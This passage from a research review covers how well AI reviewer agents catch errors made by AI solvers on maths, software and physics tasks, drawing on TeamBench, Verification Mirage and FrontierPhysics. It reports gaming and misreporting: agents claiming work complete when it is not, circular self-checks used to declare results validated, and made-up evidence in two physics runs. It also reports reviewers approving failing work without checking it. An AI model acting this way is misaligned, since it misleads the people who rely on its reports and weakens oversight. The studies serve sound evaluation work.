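| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

Much of the gain with the answer key requires no reasoning. The common-sense questions have five options. If GPT-3.5 had guessed among the remaining options each time its answer didn't match the key, two retries would have raised its score from 75.8% to about 88%.

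GPT-3.5's score on the same questions fell by half when it reviewed its answers without the answer key. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options are plausible enough that asking the model to review its answer pushes it towards a different one.

They also found two flaws in how others had measured the benefit. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that criticised one another's answers scored 83.0% on school mathematics after nine responses, but a majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%. On a writing task, the self-check had helped only because its prompt contained instructions missing from the original one. When the original prompt included complete instructions, the self-check lowered the score from 81.8% to 75.1%. Any benefit from the reviewer in Physics Supernova may have the same explanation, because the reviewer reminded the agent to use its graph reader.

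Newer models trained to reason at length often reconsider a step before they give an answer. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. These phrases don't prove that a model checked anything, but they are consistent with the paper's other finding that a separate self-check added almost nothing for Qwen3 and DeepSeek.

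Models also fail to correct some mistakes inserted into their own working. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), every model recovered from some inserted errors, but only DeepSeek-R1 avoided a meaningful loss of accuracy. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that most models missed errors in their own output that they could catch when the same errors came from an external source. Adding the word "Wait" after the error prompted many corrections, and several reasoning models produced such words by themselves.

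The 2023 result therefore doesn't generally hold for newer models. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports consistent gains for DeepSeek-R1 from repeated refinement, though with diminishing returns. This conflicts less with Lu and colleagues' results than it seems to, because the DeepSeek models they tested were much smaller than R1 and only accepted or rejected answers instead of revising them. Self-checks can still do harm, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on expert-level questions and the mixed scores on textbook physics showed.

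### TeamBench: half of the failing work approved

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TeamBench*, separated the reviewer from the solver more strictly than most systems do. Their tasks are mostly software repairs and data work. Each of three agents runs in its own sealed environment with limited permissions:

- The *planner* reads the full requirements and sends instructions, but it cannot change any files.
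- The *executor*, which is the solver, writes and runs the code. It sees only a short summary of the task and the planner's messages.
- The *verifier*, which is the reviewer, reads the requirements, the solver's files and its test logs, then approves or rejects the work. It cannot run any code.

A fixed script then grades the result. Kim and colleagues tried all 27 ways of assigning three small models to the three roles, with 25 tasks and three runs of each, for a total of 2,025 runs. The reviewer gave a valid verdict in 1,083 of them:

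| | Work failed the grader | Work passed the grader |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer approved it** | 384 | 285 |
| **Reviewer rejected it** | 394 | 20 |
| **Total** | 778 | 305 |

Reviewers approved 384 of the 778 pieces of failing work on which they gave a verdict, which is the much-quoted rate of 49.4%. The "n=1,083" printed next to that rate in the paper counts all verdicts, including those on work that passed. Reviewers rejected only 20 of the 305 pieces of passing work, a false alarm rate of 6.6%. Because they approved so much, their approval was weak evidence that the work was correct. Of the 669 pieces they approved, 43% passed the grader, compared with 28% of all work that received a verdict.

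The other 942 runs have no valid verdict, because the software failed, time ran out or the reviewer never finished. The grader automatically fails such runs, so Kim and colleagues also calculated the rate with all of them counted as failing work that the reviewer didn't approve. The 384 approvals then make up 22.3% of 1,720 runs (778 + 942). The reviewers rejected 22.9% of these runs and gave no verdict on the remaining 54.8%, so the lower rate doesn't mean that they caught the other 77.7%. The relevant rate for judging the quality of a verdict is 49.4%, which covers only the runs that have one.

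It is an average over three very different reviewers:

| Reviewer | Verdicts in 675 runs | Failing work approved | Passing work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 553 | 36% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 331 | 60% | 0% |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 199 | 77% | 19% |

GPT-5.4 Mini gave over half of the verdicts. If each model counted equally, the average would be 58%.

Some apparent false acceptances could be grading errors, as many apparent solver errors were in the Yale audit. Kim and colleagues therefore selected 57 tasks that had passed an audit. Each has at least one known solution that passes the grader, and the models tested differ in how often they succeed on it. Where possible, they also altered working code to see whether the grader would reject it. On the audited tasks, reviewers approved 38.7% of failing work, down from 49.4%. Faulty graders may explain part of the drop, but the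 audited tasks may also be easier to review.

The audit didn't settle whether the grader's verdicts were right. When three models judged 285 runs without seeing the grader's result, they agreed with one another barely more than they would have by chance.

Kim and colleagues found three patterns in the 384 false acceptances but don't say how common each was. Some reviewers, most often Haiku, approved the work without looking at the test logs. Others, most often Gemini, repeated the solver's claim that the work was complete without checking the work against the requirements. Others tried to rewrite the code instead of judging it. In a separate comparison, reviewers did this 3.6 times as often when only the prompt, and not the operating system, kept the roles separate.

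A reviewer that can run code might do better, and so might a larger model. Human reviewers were no stricter in a small pilot, however. They approved all 11 submissions from human teams, none of which passed every check when the researchers graded them later. (Their later set-up couldn't fully reproduce one of the tests, so a few may have been good enough.)

### Why the team helped weak solvers and harmed strong ones

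In another experiment, Gemini-3 Flash filled every role in the team on 155 tasks. Kim and colleagues sorted the tasks into five equal groups by how well the model had done alone. The team scored 15.7 points higher than the single agent in the group with the lowest solo scores and 8.8 points higher in the next group, but 7 to 10 points lower in the other three. Removing the reviewer raised the team's average score by 5.5 points.

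Kim and colleagues explain this as a balance between the planner's help and the reviewer's mistakes. The planner's instructions help a solver a lot when it is stuck but little when it has nearly finished, and by then the reviewer's demands can undo good work. In one run, the solver had written a patch for Django, a web framework, that would have raised its score. The reviewer asked for an unnecessary safeguard, and while adding it, the solver broke something that had worked. The formula for accuracy after review predicts such losses when a solver is already above the break-even point.

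The way the tasks were grouped probably exaggerates the pattern. Kim and colleagues grouped them by the single agent's scores, then subtracted those same scores from the team's. A task on which the single agent was unlucky is more likely to fall into the lowest group, and a second attempt of any kind will tend to score higher. In the highest group, where the single agent had scored at least 90%, the team had almost no room to improve.

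The comparison between models has a similar weakness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 7.8% of 90 tasks alone and 27.8% as a team, but it also solved 27.8% alone when it didn't have the full requirements. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did better alone without the full requirements than as a team. Something other than a lack of teammates probably lowered these models' solo scores when they had the full requirements, so the comparison may overstate how much a team helps weak solvers. The 5.5-point gain from removing the reviewer doesn't depend on sorting by solo score, so it is stronger evidence that the reviewer does harm.

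### Do models approve their own errors more readily?

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a reviewer is more lenient with its own work, which TeamBench doesn't test. It used six small open models and five sets of questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows or whether it contains a particular abnormality. In the self-checks, each model judged its own answers in a fresh session. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. The paper's other averages imply that they also accepted about 84% of their right ones, so their approval was only weak evidence that an answer was right.

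That could simply mean that these models approve almost anything. To find out, Jin and colleagues had each of the six models judge the wrong answers of all six, without identifying which model had produced each answer. This gave 122,364 judgments of 20,394 wrong answers. They used a statistical model to estimate separately how lenient each reviewer was, how convincing each solver's mistakes were, and how hard each question was to judge. They then estimated how much more likely a reviewer was to accept a wrong answer when the answer was its own.

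The odds of acceptance are the chance that a reviewer accepts an answer divided by the chance that it rejects it. All six models had higher odds of accepting their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers. The *odds ratios* were 2.32 (Lingshu), 2.37 (Phi-4), 3.17 (Qwen3-VL), 4.36 (HuatuoGPT), 5.38 (Gemma 4) and 8.53 (MedGemma). If a reviewer accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers (odds of 1.5), an odds ratio of 2.32 would mean that it accepts 78% of its own (odds of 3.5), and a ratio of 8.53 would mean that it accepts 93%.

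The cause could be a shared blind spot, or the model could favour answers in its own style. If style is the cause, the preference should be equally strong for right and wrong answers. In a further test with equal numbers of each, the preference was 7.1 percentage points stronger for wrong answers (95% interval 2.2 to 12.0). Jin and colleagues conclude that general self-preference can't fully explain their main result.

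This part of the evidence is weak. The reviewers accepted most right answers, which left less room for a preference to show. When measured in odds instead of percentage points, the preference was weaker for wrong answers than for right ones in four of the six models, but the difference wasn't significant for any model. MedGemma, which had the largest effect in the main test, favoured its own right answers about as much as its own wrong ones.

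Better evidence of blind spots comes from having the models solve questions again without seeing their first answers. Of 1,503 wrong answers, only 8% became right. In 76% of cases the model gave the same wrong answer or one compatible with it, and in the remaining 16% it made a different error or gave no clear answer. Asking the same model to solve a question again is therefore a poor check when the cause of the error remains.

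Jin and colleagues tried to fix this with a method called MirageCheck. For each answer the model has accepted, MirageCheck solves the question again without access to that answer, then turns the difference between the two answers into a narrow question about the image. A fresh session answers that question without access to either answer, and MirageCheck keeps the original answer only if the observation supports it. For the wrong sign in the Olympiad clock problem, the equivalent would be to ask which way the force points when the mass moves right, without showing either formula.

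MirageCheck cut the acceptance of wrong answers from about 73% to 40%. (The paper's text gives the starting average as 71.0%, slightly lower than in its results table.) But it also cut the acceptance of right answers, from about 84% to 62%. Over five rounds of review and revision, ordinary self-checks lowered accuracy from 41.2% to 38.6%, while accuracy with MirageCheck was almost unchanged at 41.3%.

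### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

A second reviewer helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 30% of errors. If they miss them independently, 9% of errors get past both (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). If they miss exactly the same errors, 30% still get through.

Real reviewers will usually be somewhere in between. Suppose that out of 100 errors, 20 involve a misconception the two reviewers share, and that each also misses 10 of the other 80 at random. Each misses 30 in total, just as before. Together they miss

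20 + 80 × (1/8)² ≈ 21

A third reviewer with the same misconception would lower this only to just above 20, and adding more such reviewers would never bring it below 20. Testing each reviewer alone wouldn't reveal the problem, because each one has a detection rate of 70%.

Shared errors also lower the detection rate when a single reviewer checks a solver's work. If half of the solver's errors are ones the reviewer would also make, and the reviewer catches none of those and 70% of the rest, it catches only 35% of the errors overall.

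The radiotherapy calculations gave an example from physics, where Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely noticed a missing distance correction that it also left out itself.

### How often do different models make the same mistake?

A reviewer that gets the same wrong answer as the solver will probably approve it. If the reviewer gets a different wrong answer, it may still object, and the objection will be justified even if its proposed correction is wrong. The most useful measurements therefore count how often models give the same wrong answer, not just how often they fail on the same question.

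Models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers over 350 models, finds that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models that share a developer or base architecture. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, notes that on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If models chose at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question, they would agree a third of the time.

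Two studies from other fields report even closer agreement. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts of real events by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, versus 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

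The evidence from science questions is more mixed. *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports results for three Llama models on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. All three failed on only 6.9% of the questions that at least one of them got wrong, even though they came from the same company. The overlap was 35.7% on a mathematics competition.

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different companies answer 198 GPQA questions. All four gave the same wrong answer on about six. However, the group's most common answer was right on only 37% of the questions, far below what such models usually score on GPQA. If something in the set-up caused many of the failures, this small overlap could make the models' errors look more independent than they are.

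Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks, including GPQA, and found that models shared failures more often than chance agreement on wrong answers would explain. They measured how similar two models are by how much space a compression program saves when it stores their answers to unrelated questions together. On a scale where 0 means no more shared failure than chance, shared failure averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. This link between similarity and shared failure was among the strongest on GPQA. The similarity measure could help in choosing a reviewer, though Tieman and Markou didn't check whether dissimilar models give better reviews.

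None of these studies gives a separate figure for physics. The closest evidence is anecdotal. In Schwartz's particle physics project, for example, Claude, GPT and Gemini all missed the same terms.

### A reviewer from another family

Lu and colleagues make the broadest case for using a different model as the reviewer. They tested 37 models on nine sets of questions and calculated how much accuracy would rise if a solver kept trying until the reviewer accepted an answer. Reviewers from a different model family helped most, reviewers from the solver's own family helped less, and self-checks helped least. Reviewers also accepted more wrong answers when the solver's written solutions resembled their own.

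Part of this advantage may come from how hard the errors are to spot rather than from family. A strong model's own errors are mostly on hard questions, where mistakes are difficult for anyone to spot. When it reviews other families, many of the solvers are weaker and make mistakes that are easier to spot. *Verification Mirage* avoids this problem by having every reviewer judge the same wrong answers, and it still found a preference for own errors. But its models were small and its questions were about images.

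Lu and colleagues also found that review helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with GPQA, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as finding it. A physics calculation usually requires both mathematics and subject knowledge, so a reviewer may be better at catching algebra slips than at noticing a law applied where it doesn't hold.

Song tested whether reviews by two different models find more errors than two reviews by the same model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by a model from another company found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer, not a different one. A review by the smaller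 Gemini 2.5 Flash was no better than one by Claude. Because the errors were planted, the experiment can't show how well Claude finds its own.

The physics evidence in earlier sections also gives no simple rule about whether a reviewer should come from a different model family. In Re4, GPT-4.1-mini's reviews improved its own results nearly as much as those of two other models, though mostly on programs that had crashed. Qwen3-32B comes from a different family than the three models whose Humanity's Last Exam solutions it reviewed, yet it flagged sound solutions almost as often as flawed ones. A different family isn't always necessary. Claude Opus 5.5, from the same company as Sonnet 5.5, included the distance correction in all 20 of its own radiotherapy calculations.

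No experiment described here compares a reviewer from the solver's model family with an equally capable one from another family on the solver's own physics errors. Until one does, the safest way to choose a reviewer is to measure its detection and false alarm rates on a sample of the solver's wrong and right answers. A reviewer from another family is a sensible first candidate, provided it can do the physics.

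## Correct objections that change nothing: a test on 4,181 problems

A reviewer may correctly object to an answer, and the solver may still submit it unchanged. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens on 4,181 competition mathematics problems. (They are not the Yang and colleagues who wrote the self-check study.) A dedicated reviewer's objections were more often right than those from a group of equal peers, but they led to far fewer corrections.

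### Four procedures, one model

The problems come from Omni-MATH 2, a cleaned collection of olympiad-style questions in ten levels of difficulty. The open model gpt-oss-120b played every role, including that of the *evaluator*, which compares submitted answers with the answer key. There were four procedures:

1. The model solves the problem once and submits its answer.
2. A single agent submits up to three answers. After each failure it gets a hint that doesn't reveal the answer, and a short record of what it has already tried.
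3. In the pipeline, a planner breaks the problem down and a solver works out an answer. A reviewer then approves the answer or explains what is wrong and sends it back. There are at most two such rounds before each submission, and the objection reaches the solver in a separate field for advice.
4. In the open discussion, three peers rate their confidence and can propose answers, and one of them speaks at each turn. Once there is a candidate answer, each peer approves it, rejects it or proposes a revision, which can replace it. The group submits an answer only when all three approve.

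The pipeline and the discussion can also submit up to three answers, with hints between them. The tokens in the table below are the short pieces of text that a model generates.

| Procedure | Right on first submission | Final accuracy | Tokens per problem | Evaluator calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 56.8% | 56.8% | 18,385 | 1.00 |
| Single agent with retries | 57.4% | 78.8% | 48,123 | 1.69 |
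| Pipeline | 72.8% | 85.2% | 400,351 | 2.19 |
| Open discussion | 78.6% | 89.2% | 616,499 | 1.35 |

The final accuracies include help that a physicist with a new problem wouldn't have. As in the early self-check experiments, the answer key stops the loop once an answer is right, and here the system also gets a hint after a wrong submission. Retrying with this help adds 21 percentage points for the single agent, 12 for the pipeline and 11 for the discussion. After a first failure, the second submission was right 37% of the time for both the single agent and the discussion, and 32% of the time for the pipeline. The discussion's lead therefore comes from its first submissions, not from better recovery.

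Accuracy on the first submission is a better guide to what review achieves without an answer key. By that measure, the pipeline beats the single agent by 15 points and the discussion beats it by 21. But the pipeline used 8 times as many tokens per problem as the single agent, and the discussion used 13 times as many. No test gave a single agent that much computing, for example by generating many answers to each problem and taking the most common one.

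### Harder problems, larger gains

These are the final accuracies by difficulty, leaving out levels 3 and 10, which have only 20 and 15 problems:

| Level | Problems | Single agent | Pipeline | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 517 | 93% | 95% | 95% |
| 4 | 1,106 | 86% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 1,078 | 78% | 83% | 89% |
| 6 | 497 | 69% | 79% | 83% |
| 7 | 358 | 61% | 77% | 81% |
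| 8 | 328 | 69% | 84% | 87% |
| 9 | 146 | 66% | 82% | 84% |

The easiest problems left little room for improvement. From level 4 to level 9, the discussion cut the single agent's error rate by roughly half at every level. The pipeline cut it by only a seventh at level 4 but by nearly half at levels 8 and 9. In PhysicsEval, by contrast, reviewers helped less as the problems got harder. The results are hard to compare because the mathematics procedures included retries with hints, and PhysicsEval scored the quality of the written solution.

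### Precision, uptake and repair

Yang and colleagues call an objection useful if the answer under review was wrong, even if the reviewer's explanation is mistaken. Each measure below has its own denominator:

| Measure | Share of | Pipeline | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision: the answer really was wrong | all objections | 0.861 | 0.644 |
| Detection rate: the reviewer objected | reviews of wrong answers | 0.754 | 0.872 |
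| Uptake: the next answer was different | useful objections | 33.6% (1,766 of 5,253) | 93.5% (4,876 of 5,214) |
| Repair: the answer became right | useful objections | 0.051 | 0.286 |
| Repair after a change | useful objections that changed the answer | 0.151 | 0.306 |

The pipeline's reviewer had higher precision than the peers partly because a larger share of the answers it read were wrong. The published rates imply a share of about 64% for the reviewer and 52% for the peers. They also imply false alarm rates of about 22% for the reviewer and 51% for the peers. If the reviewer had read the peers' mix of right and wrong answers, its precision would have been about 0.78, still well above the peers' 0.644.

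Uptake multiplied by repair after a change gives the repair rate:

- pipeline: 0.336 × 0.151 ≈ 0.051
- discussion: 0.935 × 0.306 ≈ 0.286

The discussion's repair rate was 5.6 times the pipeline's because its answers changed 2.8 times as often and the changes were twice as likely to be right. Low uptake is only part of the pipeline's problem. If the pipeline had changed its answers as often as the discussion did, but its changes had been no more likely to be right, its repair rate would have been about 14%, half the discussion's.

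Even in the discussion, 69% of the changed answers were still wrong. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) found the same pattern in debates and self-checks with five older models. Across 14 combinations of model, benchmark and method, between 53% and 94% of changed answers were wrong. For gpt-oss-120b on hard mathematics problems, 67% were wrong in self-checks and 73% in debates.

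One example from the pipeline shows why uptake and repair need separate measures. The problem asks for the largest starting value a₀ for which the sequence

aₙ₊₁ = aₙ² − 2^(1 − 2020·2ⁿ)

stays bounded. The right answer is 1 + 2⁻²⁰²⁰, and the solver gave 1. The reviewer correctly objected that slightly larger values also work, and proposed √(1 + 2⁻²⁰¹⁹). The pipeline submitted 1 anyway.

The reviewer's value is also wrong, although Yang and colleagues present it as a correction that the pipeline failed to use. Squaring the right answer gives 1 + 2⁻²⁰¹⁹ + 2⁻⁴⁰⁴⁰, so the reviewer's root is too small by about 2⁻⁴⁰⁴¹. If the solver had used it, this would have counted as uptake, but the answer would still have been wrong. The objection also came in the second of the two rounds, when the solver had no turn left. If the uptake rate includes such late objections, it is low partly because of the limit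 on rounds.

### Why the comparison doesn't isolate one cause

Besides telling the solver about objections differently, the discussion has no planner, allows more rounds than the pipeline, shows everyone the same candidate answer and requires unanimous approval. A peer's revision can also replace the candidate directly, whereas the pipeline's reviewer can only advise. The 93.5% uptake therefore results partly from these rules and doesn't show that a solver was persuaded.

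Two further results suggest that uptake doesn't explain most of the difference in accuracy. From the first candidate to the last one before submission, the share of right answers rose by 5.8 points in the pipeline and 6.7 in the discussion, a small difference compared with the gap in uptake. The peers corrected more wrong answers, but they also changed more right answers to wrong ones and had fewer wrong answers to begin with. At level 9, the pipeline's final accuracy was within two points of the discussion's, although its uptake on hard problems was still only about a third.

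Uptake can also be high with a separate reviewer. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, used a simpler loop on 100 Omni-MATH problems with numerical answers. The solver, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, received its own solution and the critique, then revised the solution once. With gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer, the solver changed 24 of the 27 wrong answers that the reviewer flagged (89%), and 12 of them became right. Accuracy rose from 52% to 64%. The sample is small and the solver is a different model, but the uptake is close to that of the peers.

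### Two changes to the pipeline

Yang and colleagues also changed how the objection reached the solver but kept the roles, model and number of rounds the same. In one version, the solver had to begin its reply by acknowledging what the reviewer had noted. In the other, the objection appeared in the solver's working context, next to the current answer, instead of only in the advice field.

| Version of the pipeline | Final accuracy | Uptake | Repair |
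|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.2% | 0.336 | 0.051 |
| Forced acknowledgement | 82.5% | 0.200 | 0.032 |
| Objection in the working context | 86.3% | 0.247 | 0.044 |

(A chart in the paper gives slightly lower uptake for the two new versions, 0.175 and 0.227.)

Forced acknowledgement made everything worse. The likely reason is that a solver can write the required sentence and then repeat its old answer.

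Moving the objection into the working context improved accuracy by 1.1 points, or about 46 problems. Uptake was higher than with forced acknowledgement, which Yang and colleagues treat as partial support for the idea that more direct criticism gets more uptake. But uptake was lower than in the original pipeline, which is the more natural comparison, so the accuracy gain must have come from something other than uptake. One possibility they mention is that the solver got more problems right before any useful objection came up.

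Allowing more rounds of review also raised accuracy to 86.3%, but the share of mistaken objections that turned a right answer into a wrong one rose from 8% to 18%.

Training can also make agents more likely to use a reviewer's feedback. In *CAST* (2026), tool-using agents trained on critiques resisted feedback about half as often as untrained ones.

### With Gemma 3, the pipeline wins

A smaller test with Gemma 3 27B in all the acting roles used 835 of the problems, with the same evaluator as before.

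| Gemma 3 | First submission | Final accuracy | Precision | Uptake | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent with retries | 42.5% | 60.5% | – | – | – |
| Pipeline | 43.4% | 65.6% | 0.881 | 0.092 | 0.009 |
| Open discussion | 38.3% | 58.7% | 0.722 | 0.742 | 0.174 |

The dedicated reviewer was again more precise and again had much less effect on the next answer. But this time the pipeline had the highest accuracy, and the discussion did worse than a single agent, so high uptake does not guarantee a good result. The pipeline's review also did little before the first submission, where the pipeline led the single agent by less than one point. Most of its lead appeared only after the evaluator had rejected an answer.

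### Problem 47

In *Dual-Track CoT*, Patil, Ramesh and Chatterjee (2026) give a simpler example of ignored criticism. They trained a small Llama model to play two roles on school mathematics problems. The solver proposes one step at a time, and the reviewer scores each step from 0 to 3 and gives a hint if the score is low.

Problem 47 is about a supply of sticky notes. The notes someone starts with plus those they buy must equal the notes they use plus those left over, so

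bought = used + left over − start

The solver instead calculated start + used − left over. With invented numbers of 50 notes at the start, 100 used and 23 left over, the right answer is 73, but the solver's formula gives 127. The reviewer pointed out that the equation didn't account for 23 of the notes, but the solver kept the faulty formula through several retries. The reviewer then raised its score and accepted a step with the same mistake. The system accepts any step after a fixed number of retries, so a persistent error eventually gets through even if the reviewer keeps rejecting it.

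Another hint in the same study worked at once. The solver had to find the distance between two stops on a trip and calculated 60 − 45 = 15 miles. The hint gave the correct calculation, 40 − 15 = 25, and the solver copied it. A hint that supplies the missing number may be easier to act on than one that requires a new plan.

The reviewer in this study also rejected correct steps and approved wrong ones, such as converting 150% to 0.15. The full system solved 36 of 50 problems, while the untrained model solved 39 when it just wrote out its reasoning.

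Better feedback reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Feedback Friction*, the model that wrote the feedback had the answer key, and solvers could try up to ten times. On the GPQA science questions, even the best solvers ended 3–8% below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback. On most of the questions Claude 3.7 still got wrong, it had failed to use clear and accurate feedback. The solver's confidence in its first answer didn't explain the resistance to feedback.

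### When ignoring the reviewer is right

About 36% of the peers' objections were to right answers. After such an objection, the next answer changed 65% of the time in the discussion and 20% of the time in the pipeline. The answer was still right at the end of the review in 71% of these cases in the discussion and 92% in the pipeline, because some of the changes did no lasting damage. The pipeline seldom changed an answer after an objection, which made it slow to correct errors but also protected its right answers.

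We can combine the rates to compare the benefit with the harm. For every 1,000 reviews, the objections led to about this many changes:

| | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 25 | 6 | 19 |
| Discussion | 129 | 73 | 56 |

Acting on objections raised accuracy here because about half the answers the peers reviewed were wrong. If the same rates held on easier problems, the formula for accuracy after review predicts that acting on the peers' objections would lower accuracy once more than about 62% of the answers were right before review.

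Tanveer reports a case in which the solver was usually right to resist mistaken objections. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite checked its own work, it rejected 18 of its 52 right answers. On revision it kept 15 of them and changed the other three, all of which became wrong. Accuracy after the self-check was 58%, but it would have been 43% if the solver had also made the other 15 wrong. The solver changed wrong answers more readily, revising 32 of the 41 that the self-check rejected. Few right answers may therefore become wrong even when the reviewer is poor, because the solver can ignore its mistaken objections.

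The solver needs a way to tell good objections from bad ones. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, had five Gemini models write down their main claims, the checks behind them and their confidence before reading any criticism. The test paired 75 passing drafts of reports and calculations with mistaken criticism, and 25 flawed drafts with valid criticism.

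| Method | Passing drafts spoiled | Flawed drafts fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 41 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
| Record written after reading the criticism | 34 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
| Record written before reading it | 9 of 75 | 23 of 25 |

The timing matters because a model that has already read the criticism tends to write a record that agrees with it. Telling the models to stand firm worked less well. In a separate test on exam questions, stronger versions of this instruction made them reject more mistaken hints but also more valid ones.

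A record can also preserve an error. In a finance test, some of the smaller models started with a wrong calculation, and keeping it lowered their accuracy. A physics solver could record a limiting case or a convergence test before the review, but the record would only be as reliable as those checks.

### From mathematics to numerical physics

Uptake and repair are as easy to separate in physics as in mathematics. The iron study already gave an example of low uptake, in which six agents kept a setting despite being corrected. The rates will probably differ in physics, because they changed greatly when Gemma 3 replaced gpt-oss-120b on the same kind of problem, and because a physics solver can also run code to test an objection.

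The closest measurements for that situation are in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which studied ten agents that complete computer tasks by typing commands and test their own work by running it. The agents' checks detected 61% of wrong first solutions, and 93% of the errors they reported were real. The agents repaired 49% of the errors they detected, ranging from 24% to 76% between models. Repair was more common than in either mathematics procedure, perhaps because a failed test gives the solver a specific problem to fix and a way to check the fix. But these were self-checks on different tasks, and the agents could keep working after a failed repair. Ordinary tests also miss many errors in physics code, such as the nuclear radius that was 22% too large.

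Uptake also needs a different definition in physics. Competition answers are exact, so any change is easy to see. A numerical result, however, can change in its last digits because of a finer grid, even if the solver ignored the objection. Conversely, a solver that goes back to the stated solar power in the photon problem corrects a real fault, but a 5% grading tolerance would hide the change. To measure uptake in physics, experimenters would have to check whether the solver changed the input, equation or line of code that the reviewer objected to, and separately whether the new result is right.

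## Reviewing research-level physics: disagreement and false alarms

In a research project, an agent can get the right number from an invalid argument or choose a method that specialists would dispute. A reviewer then has to judge the argument and the method as well as the result, and its objections are harder to check. Even experts may have to redo part of the work to find out which ones are right.

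### Fifty-six research projects

*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) turns physicists' own projects into tests for agents. Its 56 tasks come from 42 researchers and cover nine fields, including astrophysics, fluid dynamics and quantum information. The original projects took about 270 days on average. The agent gets a brief like one a research supervisor might write at the start of a project. It doesn't get the resulting paper, as it would in PRBench. It has ten hours to do the research, then submits numerical results and its own paper.

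In one task, a laser drives a chain of atoms, and the agent has to find the laser frequency at which the chain changes from a disordered to an ordered state. The agent can take measurements on a simulated apparatus that holds at most three atoms. It must use these measurements to build a model accurate enough to predict the behavior of much longer chains.

Test scripts first compare the agent's numbers with reference values. A reviewer agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, also reads the paper, the code and a full record of the agent's actions, and judges them by criteria that the task's author wrote. Some criteria are *blockers*, which must be met for the science to be valid. A run passes only if it meets every blocker and passes every test. The reviewer never sends work back for revision, so the benchmark tests the reviewer's judgement but not the repair of errors.

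Each agent attempted every task three times, for a total of 168 runs. These are six of the 26 configurations tested:

| Agent | Passed the numerical tests | Passed the tests and the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.8% | 27.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra (maximum reasoning) | 39.3% | 23.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.3% | 19.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.0% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31.5% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7.7% | 0% |

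The first three are too close to rank with confidence. Astra, which solved nearly all the theory problems in TheoPhysEval, passed fewer than a quarter of these runs.

The reviewer had a large effect on the scores. Of the runs that had passed the numerical tests, it rejected 31 of 77 from Opus and 39 of 53 from Gemini 4 Argon. Many of these rejections were not for wrong numbers. In a task on ageing glass, for instance, Astra passed all the numerical tests in every run but left out a required comparison of two models.

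### Why the runs failed

The physicists who set the tasks read Astra's 168 runs at its second-highest reasoning setting, and a second group checked their reports. The original grading had failed 143 of these runs. A run could have several labels for its faults. The most common label was a lack of rigorous reasoning (48%), followed by missing expert intuition (34%), poor use of the literature (27%) and failure to follow the instructions (26%). Fewer than one in five failed runs had a label for wrong physics, and the experts found made-up evidence in two of the 168 runs.

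A typical lapse in rigour was a circular check, in which the agent tested its result with a method that depended on the same wrong assumption. In all three runs of a task on how polymers scatter radiation, the agent kept an incorrect sign rule and adjusted other parameters to compensate. It then declared the model validated, although its appendices recorded the unresolved problem. A reviewer that read only the main conclusions could easily have believed them.

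In another task, the agent had to measure the characteristic distance of a pattern that sound waves in the early universe left in the spacing of galaxies. Its program returned a precise distance even for data without the pattern. A single run on such data would reveal this fault, which tests on data containing the pattern would miss.

Missing intuition is harder to write a test for. In all three runs of the task with the chain of atoms, the agent took more measurements than a real experiment would allow and didn't calibrate the apparatus, and the simulator allowed both.

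### Two reviewers on the same work

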